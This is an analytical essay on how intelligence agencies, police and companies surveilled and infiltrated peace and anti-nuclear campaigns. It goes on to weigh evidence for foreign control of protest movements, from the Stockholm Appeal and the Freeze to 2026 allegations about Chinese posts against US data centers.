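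Many of MI5's files on CND members dated from the 1960s, when it classed CND as subversive and recorded active members as communist sympathisers. Barbara Egglestone, the national organiser of Christian CND, had a file although she was neither a Communist nor a sympathiser. According to Davies, MI5's registry accepted new files only under a few headings, such as "Communist" and "Unaffiliated Revolutionary", and none fitted a Christian who opposed nuclear weapons. Its clerks also required proof that a person belonged to a subversive organisation, so officers spent much of their time obtaining copies of membership cards, sometimes by burglary. In 1955 they broke into a flat in Mayfair and copied the Communist Party's 50,000 membership files in one night.

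Harry Newton, a lecturer in trade union studies, was MI5's informant at CND's headquarters. MI5 had recruited him in the 1950s, when he belonged to the Communist Party. He joined CND in 1982, attended its annual conference for MI5 and then helped in the office. Massiter called his reports "fairly low level stuff". They were also misleading, because Newton saw Communists everywhere and suspected that Bruce Kent, CND's general secretary and a Catholic priest, was secretly one. Massiter saw no justification for this suspicion, but it could still go into Kent's MI5 file, which filled two thick volumes. Labour Outlook's *Kate Hudson gives evidence to the Spycops inquiry over CND infiltration* (2024) reprints a passage in which Kent remembers chatting with "nice old Harry Newton" over the office sink.

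The clearest case of interception is the tap on John Cox, a vice-president of CND. A Home Secretary could approve a tap only for major subversive, terrorist or espionage activity, when the information bore directly on the defence of the realm and ordinary methods had failed or were unlikely to work. Davies reports that Massiter's superiors asked her to find a "suitable candidate" for a tap on CND, although the rules assumed that officers would start with a suspect. She chose Cox because he was a Communist and, living in Wales, had to telephone headquarters often. MI5 already knew from its surveillance of the Communist Party that he was doing nothing untoward in CND, and an officer had noted this in his file. Leon Brittan signed the warrant in August 1983.

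Massiter said the tap had added "not a lot really that we didn't already know" about Cox. It was more useful for hearing the people he spoke to, including Kent and CND's chair, Joan Ruddock, for whom MI5 had no warrant. Officers had first discussed a tap in April but waited until after the June general election because they feared that people would question their motives if it came out.

Massiter had resigned in disagreement, and ministers refused to confirm or deny individual taps. But she had run the inquiry herself, and many of her claims reflect badly on her own work. Davies also relied on unnamed officers, so his more colourful stories deserve less weight, such as the one about a fake file that staff supposedly kept ready for visiting Home Secretaries. CND complained to a new tribunal about the tap and lost. It lost in the High Court too, although the judge accepted that it had "an arguable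 case", according to *British State Collection, Collation & Use of Information & Intelligence* (Rockett, 1987), a study from Bradford University's School of Peace Studies.

### The CIA and Women Strike for Peace

Women Strike for Peace began in November 1961, when tens of thousands of American women held a one-day strike against nuclear testing. By 1967 it also opposed the Vietnam War. In February of that year the CIA's Office of Security, which protected the agency's buildings and staff, started a project called MERRIMAC to get early warning of demonstrations in Washington. Four or five part-time agents first mingled with the crowd at public events. By April they had orders to join Women Strike for Peace, the Washington Peace Center and two civil rights groups. They were to show interest and make small donations with CIA money but not to lead, which in CIA director Richard Helms's terms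 was infiltration rather than penetration.

The operation was cheap. The office paid about a dozen agents $100 a month or less, according to Time's *Rocky's Probe*. In July 1967 a CIA officer wrote that the groups had been "very quiet" for the past month and showed no sign of planning anything against the agency, according to the CIA's *Project Merrimack* (1967). Another CIA memorandum in August also reported no such sign, and enclosed the names and addresses of 147 people to whom Dagmar Wilson, the founder of Women Strike for Peace, sent the group's newsletter.

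By then the agents were also trying to find out how much money each group had and where it came from. They photographed cars at meetings to trace the owners and followed some speakers home. The agency did face danger in these years. In the autumn of 1968, a bomb destroyed its recruiting office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The Rockefeller Commission accepted that the CIA could infiltrate a group that clearly threatened its staff or buildings if the FBI and police could not cover the threat. But it found that MERRIMAC had gone far beyond that and exceeded the agency's legal authority.

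One agent did learn that a group was receiving money from abroad, which was of real counterintelligence value. The Commission did not name the group. Helms told the president, then handed the information and the agent to the FBI, because the CIA had no power to pursue the matter at home. This discovery is the best argument for the project, although it was accidental and fell under the FBI's responsibilities. The Office of Security wound down MERRIMAC in late 1968, once Washington's police could collect the same information themselves.

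MERRIMAC's reports also went to a larger CIA programme called CHAOS, which the Rockefeller Commission's *Special Operations Group* describes in detail. CHAOS began in August 1967 because President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign powers were behind the unrest in American cities and universities. In November the CIA told him that it had found little evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement and no evidence of significant foreign money. The White House kept asking, and in June 1969 an aide to President Nixon gave the agency ten days to explain what gaps in its intelligence collection might account for these findings. The CIA replied that it had found very little evidence of Communist funding or training and none of Communist control.

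Each negative answer led to more collection, because a president who disbelieved it could blame a shortage of agents. By the end, CHAOS had 52 staff. In six years it compiled about 13,000 files, including files on 7,200 Americans, and a computer index of more than 300,000 people and organisations. Its staff wrote 3,000 memoranda for the FBI but only 37 for senior officials. Helms knew the work was improper. When he sent Henry Kissinger a study of student protest in 1969, he wrote that its section on American students was outside the agency's charter and would prove "most embarrassing" if it became known.

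### The FBI and the Freeze

The FBI watched the next generation of campaigners under the looser rules for investigating suspected foreign influence. In March 1983, an informant was reporting to its New York office on public speaking engagements by Randall Caroline Forsberg, the author of the Freeze proposal. In California, several federal agencies monitored the meetings and protests of the Livermore Action Group, which opposed a nuclear weapons laboratory.

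CBS News' *FBI Spied On Americans* reported in 2001 that the FBI had watched thousands of people in the 1980s to limit the influence of Soviet propaganda. They included members of the peace group SANE/Freeze and of the Gray Panthers, a campaign for older people. One file concerned Melvin Beckman, a Catholic priest in Omaha who opposed military training in junior high schools. Another contained a 1989 letter about labour law by Barney Frank, a member of Congress. The files continue until at least 1993, more than a year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

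David Major, who advised President Reagan on counterintelligence, defended the programme on the grounds that Soviet manipulation of opinion was real. He was right about the manipulation. For example, the KGB forged a racist leaflet that appeared under the Ku Klux Klan's name before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics. But to find a Soviet forger, it makes more sense to start with the forgery, or with Soviet officers in America, than with a priest in Omaha. A worse problem was that Robert Hanssen, who signed off on many of the programme's documents, was spying for Moscow, so the KGB had a man inside the FBI's effort to stop KGB influence.

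### Officers who joined the peace movement

From 1968 to 2008 the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of the Metropolitan Police, sent officers to live as activists for years at a time. Many took the names of dead children. At least five worked in the anti-nuclear movement in the early 1980s, according to *UCPI* (2024), a report on the Undercover Policing Inquiry's hearings by Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, which supports people the police spied on. Three of these officers gave detailed evidence.

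| Officer and cover name | Where and when | Role in the group | The officer's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| HN65, "John Kerry" | Hampstead CND, early 1980s | Chair, though he preferred "facilitator" | CND was not subversive, and its members "really were nice people" |
| HN88, "Timothy Spence" | Hackney CND, from February 1984 | Secretary | His target groups were not subversive and committed only minor offences |
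| HN33, "Lee Bonser" | Lambeth Women for Peace and the Greenham Common peace camp, 1983–1986 | Took minutes and sometimes ran meetings | Her reports did not contribute much to policing |

The officers reported home addresses, jobs, cars, sexual orientation and gossip. One wrote that a woman had won a position in CND more through her "'glamour' image" than through ability. Another report, from October 1982, set out the London region's plans for the next general election, which included canvassing in Margaret Thatcher's constituency. Asked whether reports like his might have served political ends, HN65 said that any Special Branch report might have. In the Public Interest Law Centre's *A Hugely Controversial Chapter in the History of Political Policing in Britain* (2024), CND's solicitors say that police reports reached the defence ministry and helped the Conservatives in the 1983 election.

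HN33, an undercover police officer, remembered a superintendent telling her that the prime minister wanted to know what the Greenham women were doing, though he may have been exaggerating to recruit her. Some of the women were suing President Reagan over the missiles. Rebecca Johnson, a plaintiff, and Jane Hickman, their solicitor, believe that HN33 sat in on confidential discussions of the case. If she did, the need to police marches and blockades could not justify her presence at meetings between lawyers and their clients.

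HN65 defended his reports on peaceful events by saying that it is as important to know when nothing will happen as when something will. He has a point, since a force that expects a quiet march can send fewer officers. Oliver Sanders KC, who represents former undercover officers, says the squad's reports were valuable to public order policing. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance notes that fewer than half of the squad's 1992 reports, 611 of 1,425, concerned public order. Sanders also complains that the Inquiry never questioned the Special Branch officers who turned the reports into threat assessments, and he is right that their evidence would help. But Special Branch underestimated turnout at the October 1983 march by about two-thirds while it had HN65 inside CND.

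Sir John Mitting, the judge who chairs the Inquiry, has so far reported on the years 1968 to 1982. He found that the police should have disbanded the squad in the 1970s, and that only three of the more than 1,000 groups it infiltrated were legitimate targets (Garden Court Chambers, *The end did not justify the means*). He declined to decide whether the squad was a tool of "a conservative state" against radical change, because he thought another opinion based on limited evidence would serve no useful purpose (Mitting, *Tranche 1 Interim Report*).

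Evidence about the later years has mostly been unfavourable to the police. In July 2024 the Metropolitan Police admitted "unnecessary reporting on political and social justice campaigns". Its strongest apology, for "unacceptable political policing", concerned anti-racist and justice groups. It still opposed a general ban on undercover officers taking senior positions in the groups they join. By October 1992, MI5 had already stopped identifying ordinary members of groups it considered subversive, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 13 Oct 2025* (2025).

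In 2026 the Inquiry heard from Jon Boutcher, an experienced counter-terrorism officer who took over the squad in October 2007 and closed it within five months. *The SDS Was Not a Rogue Unit* (Public Interest Law Centre, 2026) reports that he closed it before he knew about many of its worst abuses, including officers' sexual relationships with activists. He did so because he could not see why the police were using such an intrusive method on protest groups, and because some of the successes claimed for it were exaggerated. The centre represents people the squad spied on, but Boutcher was a senior officer who did not object to undercover policing in general. Mitting's interim findings on the later years should appear in 2027, according to *Undercover Policing Inquiry* (Hodge Jones & Allen, 2026). The Metropolitan Police destroyed a file on CND in 2021, after the Inquiry had ordered it to preserve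 documents, so Mitting will not have that file as evidence.

### Companies and local police against the opponents of reactors

State police and electricity companies monitored opponents of nuclear power in the United States more often than national agencies did. In 1974 it emerged that the Texas state police had a file on Robert Pomeroy, an airline pilot who led opposition to a planned reactor. In 1975 the Virginia Electric and Power Company asked the state legislature for a private police force with powers of arrest, but did not get one. Former Georgia Power investigators later said its security department kept files on the company's critics. In 1977 two undercover officers joined protesters at the Diablo Canyon plant in California and were arrested with them.

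Such intelligence could be poor. Before the 1977 occupation at Seabrook, a New Hampshire police officer passed on a warning from followers of Lyndon LaRouche that the demonstration was a cover for terrorism. LaRouche was a conspiracy theorist whose party supported nuclear power. The occupiers police arrested were overwhelmingly peaceful. Officers can limit the harm from a bad source by checking it before passing on its claims, but a warning about terrorism is hard to hold back.

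Russell Ayres argued in *Policing Plutonium* (1975) that reactors running on plutonium would make such surveillance worse. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb, so a government with large stocks in civilian hands would feel obliged to look for thieves before anything was stolen, which would mean watching workers, neighbours and critics who were not under suspicion. This was a prediction, and the United States never built the plutonium industry he feared. His reasoning applies to any technology whose theft would be disastrous, and it explains why an official might keep files on protesters without wanting to silence them.

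Companies continued to spy after the Cold War. In 2006 a private firm working for Électricité de France (EDF), which runs France's reactors, hacked the computer of Yannick Jadot, then Greenpeace France's campaign director. A court fined EDF €1.5 million in 2011. An appeal court cleared EDF in 2013 but upheld the conviction of one of its security staff.

### Provocation, proven and suspected

The sociologist Gary Marx examined 34 American cases of informants and undercover agents in *Thoughts on a Neglected Category of Social Movement Participant* (1974). In about two-thirds of them, the agent seemed to have gone beyond collecting information to active provocation. Marx took his cases largely from press reports and court records, which rarely mention agents who only collect information. The figure therefore shows that provocation happened often enough to matter, but not how common it was among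 all agents.

The best evidence of infiltration comes from cases where an agent admitted his role and a court examined his account. In August 1971, Catholic opponents of the Vietnam War raided a draft office in Camden, New Jersey. One member of the group, their friend Robert Hardy, was an FBI informant. He testified for the defence that he had supplied tools and expertise at the FBI's expense, and that the raid would not have happened without him. The jury acquitted every defendant in 1973.

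In a more recent British case, Jim Boyling, an officer in the Special Demonstration Squad, helped organise the Carnival Against Capitalism in London in June 1999. According to the Public Interest Law Centre, he bought vehicles, hired a sound system and helped plan to block roads. The police later cited disorder at the event to justify holding thousands of people at Oxford Circus on May Day 2001. Boyling's help made a disruptive protest possible, but that does not prove that he wanted violence or urged anyone to commit it.

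There is no comparable evidence against the agents in the nuclear cases described here. The CIA's recruits in Women Strike for Peace had orders not to lead. HN88 admitted to flyposting and obstructing a road, and HN33 admitted to entering the Greenham base with many other women. Neither seems to have pushed anyone to do more than they already intended.

Marx's broader point, that an agent changes a group by joining it, still applies to these officers, who contributed to the movement's work in London. Few of the women in Lambeth owned a car, and HN33 drove them to Greenham. As chair of Hampstead CND, HN65 had a say in the agenda of every meeting. CND's general secretary, Kate Hudson, told the Inquiry that such officers could each have cast several votes as delegates.

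Campaigners suspected far more surveillance and infiltration than anyone has proved. Rockett reports that a member of CND's national council in Northumberland regularly received damaged post that had clearly been opened, while activists in Derbyshire noticed no intimidation. Davies describes MI5 operations to open letters, so the account is credible, but postal machinery could also have torn the envelopes. Rockett warned that much of the published information about MI5 was impossible to check. Suspicion was also an unreliable guide to who was an infiltrator. Women in Lambeth doubted HN33's story from the start but let her stay, and Newton seems to have raised no suspicion in CND's office.

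### What surveillance does to people

Surveillance has a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views fell by almost 30 per cent, and the longer trend also turned downwards. Interest in terrorism may have been declining for other reasons, but those would not easily explain a sudden drop in that month.

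Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an experiment with 255 people for *Under Surveillance* (2016). She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, then asked whether they would speak up online about American air strikes. The reminder made people who thought most others disagreed with them less willing to speak up, and the effect was strongest among those who considered the surveillance justified. But the study recorded only what participants said they would do online, so it is weak evidence about whether surveillance keeps people from marching.

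CND grew from a few thousand members to more than 100,000 in the years when agencies watched it most closely. This growth does not refute research on how surveillance affects participation, because members knew little about the surveillance until 1985. It is also unknown how many more people would have joined without visits like the one Madeleine Haigh received.

The strongest evidence on informants comes from East Germany, where the Stasi had about 189,000 of them in 1989, a little over one resident in a hundred. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, finds that after reunification, counties that had had more informants had less trust between people and in institutions, lower incomes, higher unemployment and fewer self-employed people. Such counties might always have been different, perhaps because the Stasi sent informants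 where people were already discontented, so the paper compares neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between Stasi districts, whose offices recruited at different rates.

East German informants could cause their neighbours to lose a job, a university place or their freedom, and nothing HN65 wrote about Hampstead had consequences on that scale. The comparison is still useful because the damage to trust lasted long after the surveillance ended. Rebecca Johnson learned the details of the infiltration at Greenham from the Inquiry, some forty years later. "The more I have learnt through the Inquiry," she told it, "the less I trust the police".

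## Allegations of foreign control

Presidents Johnson and Nixon had reason to press the CIA about foreign backing for protests. Moscow funded peace organizations, and Chinese operators have posted against American data centers. But officials who allege foreign control can usually prove only something smaller, such as a meeting, a donation or a demand that happens to suit a rival.

### Five steps from agreement to control

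A foreign state's connection to a campaign can range from trivial to criminal, and alleging a more serious connection requires stronger evidence.

| Step | What it means | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | The state wants the same outcome as the group | Public statements from both |
| Contact | Members meet or correspond with the state's officials, spies or front organisations | Witnesses, letters, records of meetings |
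| Funding | The group receives the state's money or paid help, directly or through a go-between | Bank records or an admission |
| Influence | The state gets the group to say or do something it otherwise would not | A changed demand or slogan, traceable to a foreign request |
| Control | The state decides what the group does, and members cannot overrule it | Instructions that the group obeys against its members' wishes |

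Rival states gain if a campaign against a strategic technology succeeds, so people who allege that the campaign is under foreign control can almost always start with a true claim.

A foreign service can also try to influence a campaign and fail. A spy who tells a contact to steer a committee has reason to exaggerate the result when he reports home, so only evidence from inside the committee can show whether he succeeded. Evidence that a state controls one small group in a coalition of hundreds does not show that it has any say over what the coalition does.

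### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires

In the United States, the main law on such connections is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. Congress hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter foreign propaganda, according to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. The Act does not forbid anyone to work for a foreign interest. It requires them to say so, and the duty arises when three elements come together:

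- **A foreign principal.** This can be a foreign government or party, but also a company, an association or a private person abroad, including an American who has settled there.
- **A relationship.** Someone in the United States acts as the principal's agent or employee, or at its "order, request, or under the direction or control". The request can also come through a go-between whose activities the principal mostly finances or directs.
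- **An activity.** That person does political work, publicity, fundraising or lobbying inside the United States, for the principal or in its interests. Political work includes trying to change public opinion on government policy.

The Act exempts diplomats, lawyers in court, ordinary commerce and purely academic, religious or scientific work, but academic work loses its exemption if it involves political activity. Other foreign agents must register within ten days, label the material they distribute and report their income and spending every six months. The Justice Department's counterintelligence section enforces these rules. Wilful failure to register is punishable by up to five years in prison.

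Prosecutors can also use a harsher law, Section 951 of the criminal code, against people who agree to act under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 951 cases generally involve secret or spy-like behaviour, according to *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

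A shared aim, a meeting or a donation does not by itself create a duty to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), although prosecutors can use a donation as evidence that the recipient was doing what the donor wanted. But FARA also covers acting at a foreign principal's "request", which requires much less than control. In a 1982 case about the Irish Northern Aid Committee, which raised money in America for Irish republicans, a federal appeals court placed a request somewhere between a command and a plea. A group that freely agrees to such a request can legally become a "foreign agent", a term most people associate with spying.

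The Act's vocabulary has harmed people who were not accused of anything. In early 1983 the Justice Department classified three films from the National Film Board of Canada as "political propaganda". One was *If You Love This Planet*, a lecture on nuclear war by the campaigner Helen Caldicott, which won an Academy Award that spring. Nobody disputed that the Board was a Canadian government body. Barry Keene, a California state senator, sued because he wanted to show the films without looking like a propagandist. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1987, holding that the Act used the term neutrally. Congress removed the term from the Act in 1995.

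### The Peace Information Center

W. E. B. Du Bois, the historian and co-founder of the civil rights organisation NAACP, was 82 when he became chairman of the Peace Information Center in New York in April 1950. The Center published a newsletter about peace movements abroad and sent out stickers for children to wear, according to Bunk's *When W. E. B. Du Bois Was Un-American*. It also circulated the Stockholm Appeal, a petition against atomic weapons that Joliot-Curie's committee had just issued. Pablo Picasso, Thomas Mann and the future French president Jacques Chirac signed it.

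Secretary of State Dean Acheson denounced the petition that July as Soviet propaganda, and the Justice Department told the Center to register under FARA. Du Bois refused, because registering would have meant declaring that Americans who wanted to ban the bomb were working for foreigners. The Center dissolved on 12 October 1950, after little more than six months. The government still indicted the Center, Du Bois and four colleagues in February 1951.

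In May the defendants asked a federal judge to throw out the indictment as unconstitutional. Holtzoff (1951), in *United States v. Peace Information Center*, refused, reasoning that the Act only made certain people identify themselves and did not stop anyone from expressing an idea. That is a good defence of the law as written, but it depends on registration doing a group little harm, and in 1951 few peace groups could have survived registering as the agent of a committee led by a French Communist.

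The trial opened in November. The prosecutors had to prove that the Center acted as an agent of the peace congress's committee in Paris. After they rested, Judge Matthew McGuire heard a morning of legal argument and acquitted all five defendants without sending the case to the jury, as the National Guardian's *DuBois and 4 go free; judge throws charges out* (1951) reported. The National Guardian was a left-wing weekly that sided with the defendants, but the ruling is not in doubt.

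The government could easily show that the Center and Moscow shared an aim, since Moscow wanted the American bomb outlawed. It could also show contact, because Du Bois had attended the 1949 congress in Paris. The Center had distributed the committee's text, but people often circulate petitions written by others because they agree with them, and the prosecution had no adequate evidence that the Center did so as anyone's agent.

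The indictment named the Paris committee as the foreign principal, so the prosecutors did not have to prove that Moscow directed the Center. Yet *The Arrest of W.E.B. Du Bois*, a thesis from Simon Fraser University, points out that in those years a charge of being an undeclared foreign agent implied complicity with the Soviet Union. The House Un-American Activities Committee made that accusation openly and called the petition a hoax on people hungry for peace.

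The acquittal came 13 months after the Center closed. *The 1951 Trial of the Peace Information Center and W.E.B. Du Bois*, by the lawyers at FARA.us, concludes that a FARA investigation can seriously harm an organisation and its reputation without a conviction. The government had a fair argument for disclosure, given who ran the Paris committee. But it could have published what it knew about the committee and let people decide whether to sign.

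### What Moscow and East Berlin did

The committee behind the Stockholm Appeal became the World Peace Council in 1950, and the Council fits the definition of control. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 1982 that it was the largest Soviet front organisation, with affiliates in some 185 countries, and that its programme for that year was aimed at American defence and arms control policy. Extracts from his testimony are in a White House folder at the Reagan Library, *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). In 1989 the Council acknowledged that about nine-tenths of its money had come from the Soviet Union. It campaigned hard against NATO's new missiles but ran no comparable campaign against the Soviet SS-20s, which NATO said its missiles were meant to counter.

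In the best-known case involving a single campaigner, Denmark in 1981 expelled Vladimir Merkulov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen, and arrested his contact, the writer Arne Herløv Petersen. The Danish authorities said that Merkulov had given Petersen money and promised to help pay for newspaper advertisements in which about 150 Danish artists called for a Nordic zone free of nuclear weapons. Petersen denied being an agent, and the government dropped the prosecution in 1982. Petersen's contact with Merkulov is certain, and the funding is likely. But the proposal had been popular in the Nordic countries for years, and the artists could have signed it without knowing who was paying for the advertisements.

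East Germany achieved more, because it had money, a common language and thousands of sources in the West. It financed the German Peace Union, a small West German party that helped to launch the Krefeld Appeal in November 1980. The appeal asked the West German government to withdraw its consent to NATO's missiles, and its organisers claimed more than four million signatures by 1983. It made no matching demand about Soviet missiles, and critics inside the peace movement objected to this at the time. That omission, together with East Germany's payments to some of the people who drafted the appeal, is evidence of influence.

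The Stasi also subsidised Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers who opposed the missiles. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign branch, said so in his memoirs. One of the Stasi's informants in parliament was Dirk Schneider, the Greens' spokesman on relations with East Germany. Colleagues joked that he was East Germany's representative in the party, but they did not learn until 1991 that he worked for the Stasi.

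None of this gave the Stasi control of the movement. Millions of West Germans had their own reason to sign, because the new missiles would make their towns targets. Petra Kelly and other Greens demanded disarmament on both sides, demonstrated in East Berlin, and befriended East German dissidents whom the Stasi was arresting. The Stasi would have stopped them if it had controlled the Greens.

A smaller case emerged in Britain in 1999, when Vic Allen, a retired Leeds professor who had been active in CND, admitted passing information about the campaign to the Stasi. MI5 was therefore right that somebody in CND was in contact with a hostile service. But Allen belonged to a pro-Soviet minority that failed to win over the campaign, which opposed the Soviet SS-20s as well as the American missiles.

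### President Reagan and the Freeze

When a reporter asked President Reagan on 11 November 1982 whether he had evidence of foreign involvement in the American peace movement, he said there was plenty. He added that the overwhelming majority of the Freeze's supporters were sincere, but that foreign agents "sent to help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going" had been involved in organising some of the big demonstrations, including the one in New York. By this account, the Soviet Union had helped create the movement, which would be a strong form of influence and close to control.

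The House Intelligence Committee had heard the FBI's evidence that July and released most of it late in the year. O'Malley testified that the KGB secretly passed money to the Communist Party of the United States. In 1979 the party had assigned two long-standing members to set up the US Peace Council, an American branch of the World Peace Council, and party members took the key posts. Both councils helped plan the rally of 12 June 1982. KGB officers had recently told their contacts to pay serious attention to the peace movement, report on its meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. A Soviet embassy diplomat involved in active measures had given many speeches to peace groups.

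O'Malley put the crowd at about 500,000, half the usual estimate, and said he would not attribute the large turnout to the two councils or the Communist Party. Representative Edward Boland, the committee's chairman, concluded that the hearings had produced "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement".

The FBI's evidence showed that the US Peace Council had contact with the Soviets and was very probably under their control, and that the party running it received Soviet money. The evidence on the coalition that organised the rally showed only that one of its many participants had tried to influence it. The evidence on the Freeze campaign, which had spread through churches and town meetings, showed little more than KGB interest. Reagan extended what was true of the US Peace Council to the whole movement.

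On 4 January 1983 Kenneth deGraffenreid, who dealt with intelligence matters on the National Security Council staff, told the national security adviser, William Clark, that the House report did "precisely" support the president. Clark passed this on to Reagan four days later with two pages of extracts, including O'Malley's remark about the turnout. But also on 4 January, deGraffenreid advised a press officer that the president should say no more on the subject. In his note, held in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983), he described the president's earlier remarks as a "careful and limited statement that there is influence". The attached talking point made a weaker claim, referring only to Soviet "attempts to influence" the movement, and left out the remark about the turnout. In under two months, the claim had weakened from foreign agents helping to create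 the movement to officers trying to influence it, and the staff presented the weaker version as the president's original position.

The best argument for a stronger claim came from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 20 December 1982, which deGraffenreid's office kept. The *Journal* was concerned that communists had turned the crowd's attention from the Soviet arms build-up to Reagan's defence programme, and argued that nobody serious had said they produced the crowd. The FBI reported that the US Peace Council had tried to redirect attention in this way, and the editors saw hardly any banners about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. Redirecting the crowd would be influence, but missing banners are weak evidence of it. Americans who march in New York usually address their own government, which they can vote out. The Freeze's central demand also applied equally to Moscow, so if the Soviet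 Union had been shaping the message, it had failed on the most important point.

Critics also noticed that Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze on missiles in Europe in February 1981, a few weeks before the American campaign's first national conference. But Forsberg had been circulating her proposal since 1980, so she cannot have taken it from him.

In March 1983 the House committee released another FBI report, which described extensive Soviet efforts to exploit the American peace movement but concluded that Moscow did not dominate the movement or directly control or manipulate it. The bureau had been investigating the question for years and had a strong incentive to find more, so this is strong evidence against Reagan's version. The public record is incomplete, however. The Reagan Library still withholds 36 pages of papers on active measures dated 4 January 1983, which may describe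 sources that O'Malley could not discuss in public. The FBI continued to monitor Freeze supporters after reaching its conclusion about Soviet control.

### Chinese posts about data centers

The 2026 allegations are mostly about data centers, and they also start with a real operation. In June OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the operators, writing in Chinese, asked for short English comments and cartoons about data centers raising household electricity bills. They posted this material on X while posing as Americans, next to links to genuine news stories. Their work reports covered ways to make false accounts look trustworthy and avoid detection. They also harassed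 Chinese dissidents abroad.

OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. This is more credible than a finding of great effect would have been, because OpenAI needs data centers and would gain from discrediting opponents of data centers.

In late August, X announced that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Walker (2026) reported this for Axios in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, and noted that polls showed opposition to data centers was already widespread. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online disinformation, then looked for the posts in an archive of suspended accounts. According to Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, Linvill searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible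 in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. By 1 September, X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so the two companies were very probably describing one campaign, and citing both as separate proof would count it twice. Linvill's search could only find accounts that used that hashtag. X may know of others, and a better operation would be harder to detect. But nothing found so far could explain the change in public opinion. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) compares two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split on having a data center near them, and by May 2026 opposition had reached 71 per cent. Local opponents blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion during 2025, according to The Next Web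 (2026).

Commentators still exaggerated foreign influence. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited OpenAI's report as proof that an "extraordinarily influential force" had skewed the debate, although OpenAI had described an attempt that reached almost no one.

Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, studied a wider range of material and supplied much of the evidence for a *New York Times* article in July. It found pro-Russian accounts, Chinese state media and Iranian outlets publicising American anger about data centers. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) accepts that the posts are real and that some accounts, apparently run from Bangladesh, are worrying. But he shows that nearly all the examples repeat or translate work by American journalists, such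 as thermal images first broadcast by PBS. Alethea told him that its analysis did not try to measure impact and that "to suggest so would be dishonest", although it also warned that the activity could stall permits and radicalise opposition if it continued.

After hundreds of people protested against a planned 40,000-acre data center in Utah, its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

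### Neville Roy Singham's network

In June 2026 Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centers. Days later Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*, Fox News). His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American who made a fortune in software, lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing groups in the United States. Cotton called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network and complained that nobody in it had been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Klippenstein, 2026, *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*).

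This is the most substantial of the 2026 allegations because it involves money. Cotton's claim requires Singham to be connected both to American groups and to Beijing. His funding of American groups is well documented, but the evidence connecting him to Beijing is weaker. The *New York Times* traced much of the network in 2023 and reported that he worked closely with Chinese propaganda outlets. That supports a shared aim and contact between Singham and the Chinese state. It does not show that Beijing supplied the money, since Singham had sold his company for hundreds of millions of dollars and could have funded the groups himself. He denies taking instructions from any government.

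The network is also some distance from the people at public hearings. On 17 November the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* (Catenacci, 2026). The article reported that a nearby chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a Marxist-Leninist party with links to China, had aided a coalition that blocked a $1.6 billion data center near Atlanta. The coalition's members had complained about pollution, noise and energy bills. The headline put the party "behind" them, but even if every connection in the article is sound, the chain runs from Beijing to Singham, from Singham to the party, and from the party to residents who opposed the project for their own reasons.

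Masley accepts that groups with overlapping leaders have helped to block data centers in one or two places. Organisations supported by a wealthy admirer of China have therefore had a real effect on American policy. To show that this was foreign influence, investigators would have to establish that Singham or Chinese officials asked the groups to take up the issue. Congressional committees subpoenaed groups connected with Singham in July, and Dorgan and Nomani (2026), in *Hasan Piker, far-left figures erupt over subpoenas in $39M Singham probe*, report that the groups' supporters called the inquiry a McCarthyist witch hunt.

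### The president's posts and the Justice Department's notice

On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. If China is happy about the opposition, that is a shared aim, the lowest step on the scale, whereas treason in American law means waging war on the country or helping its enemies. On 19 September he added that the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" actors.

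David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has argued, more defensibly, that blocking data centers would "hand the whole ball game to China". This is a claim about consequences, so opponents can dispute it without having to prove their loyalty.

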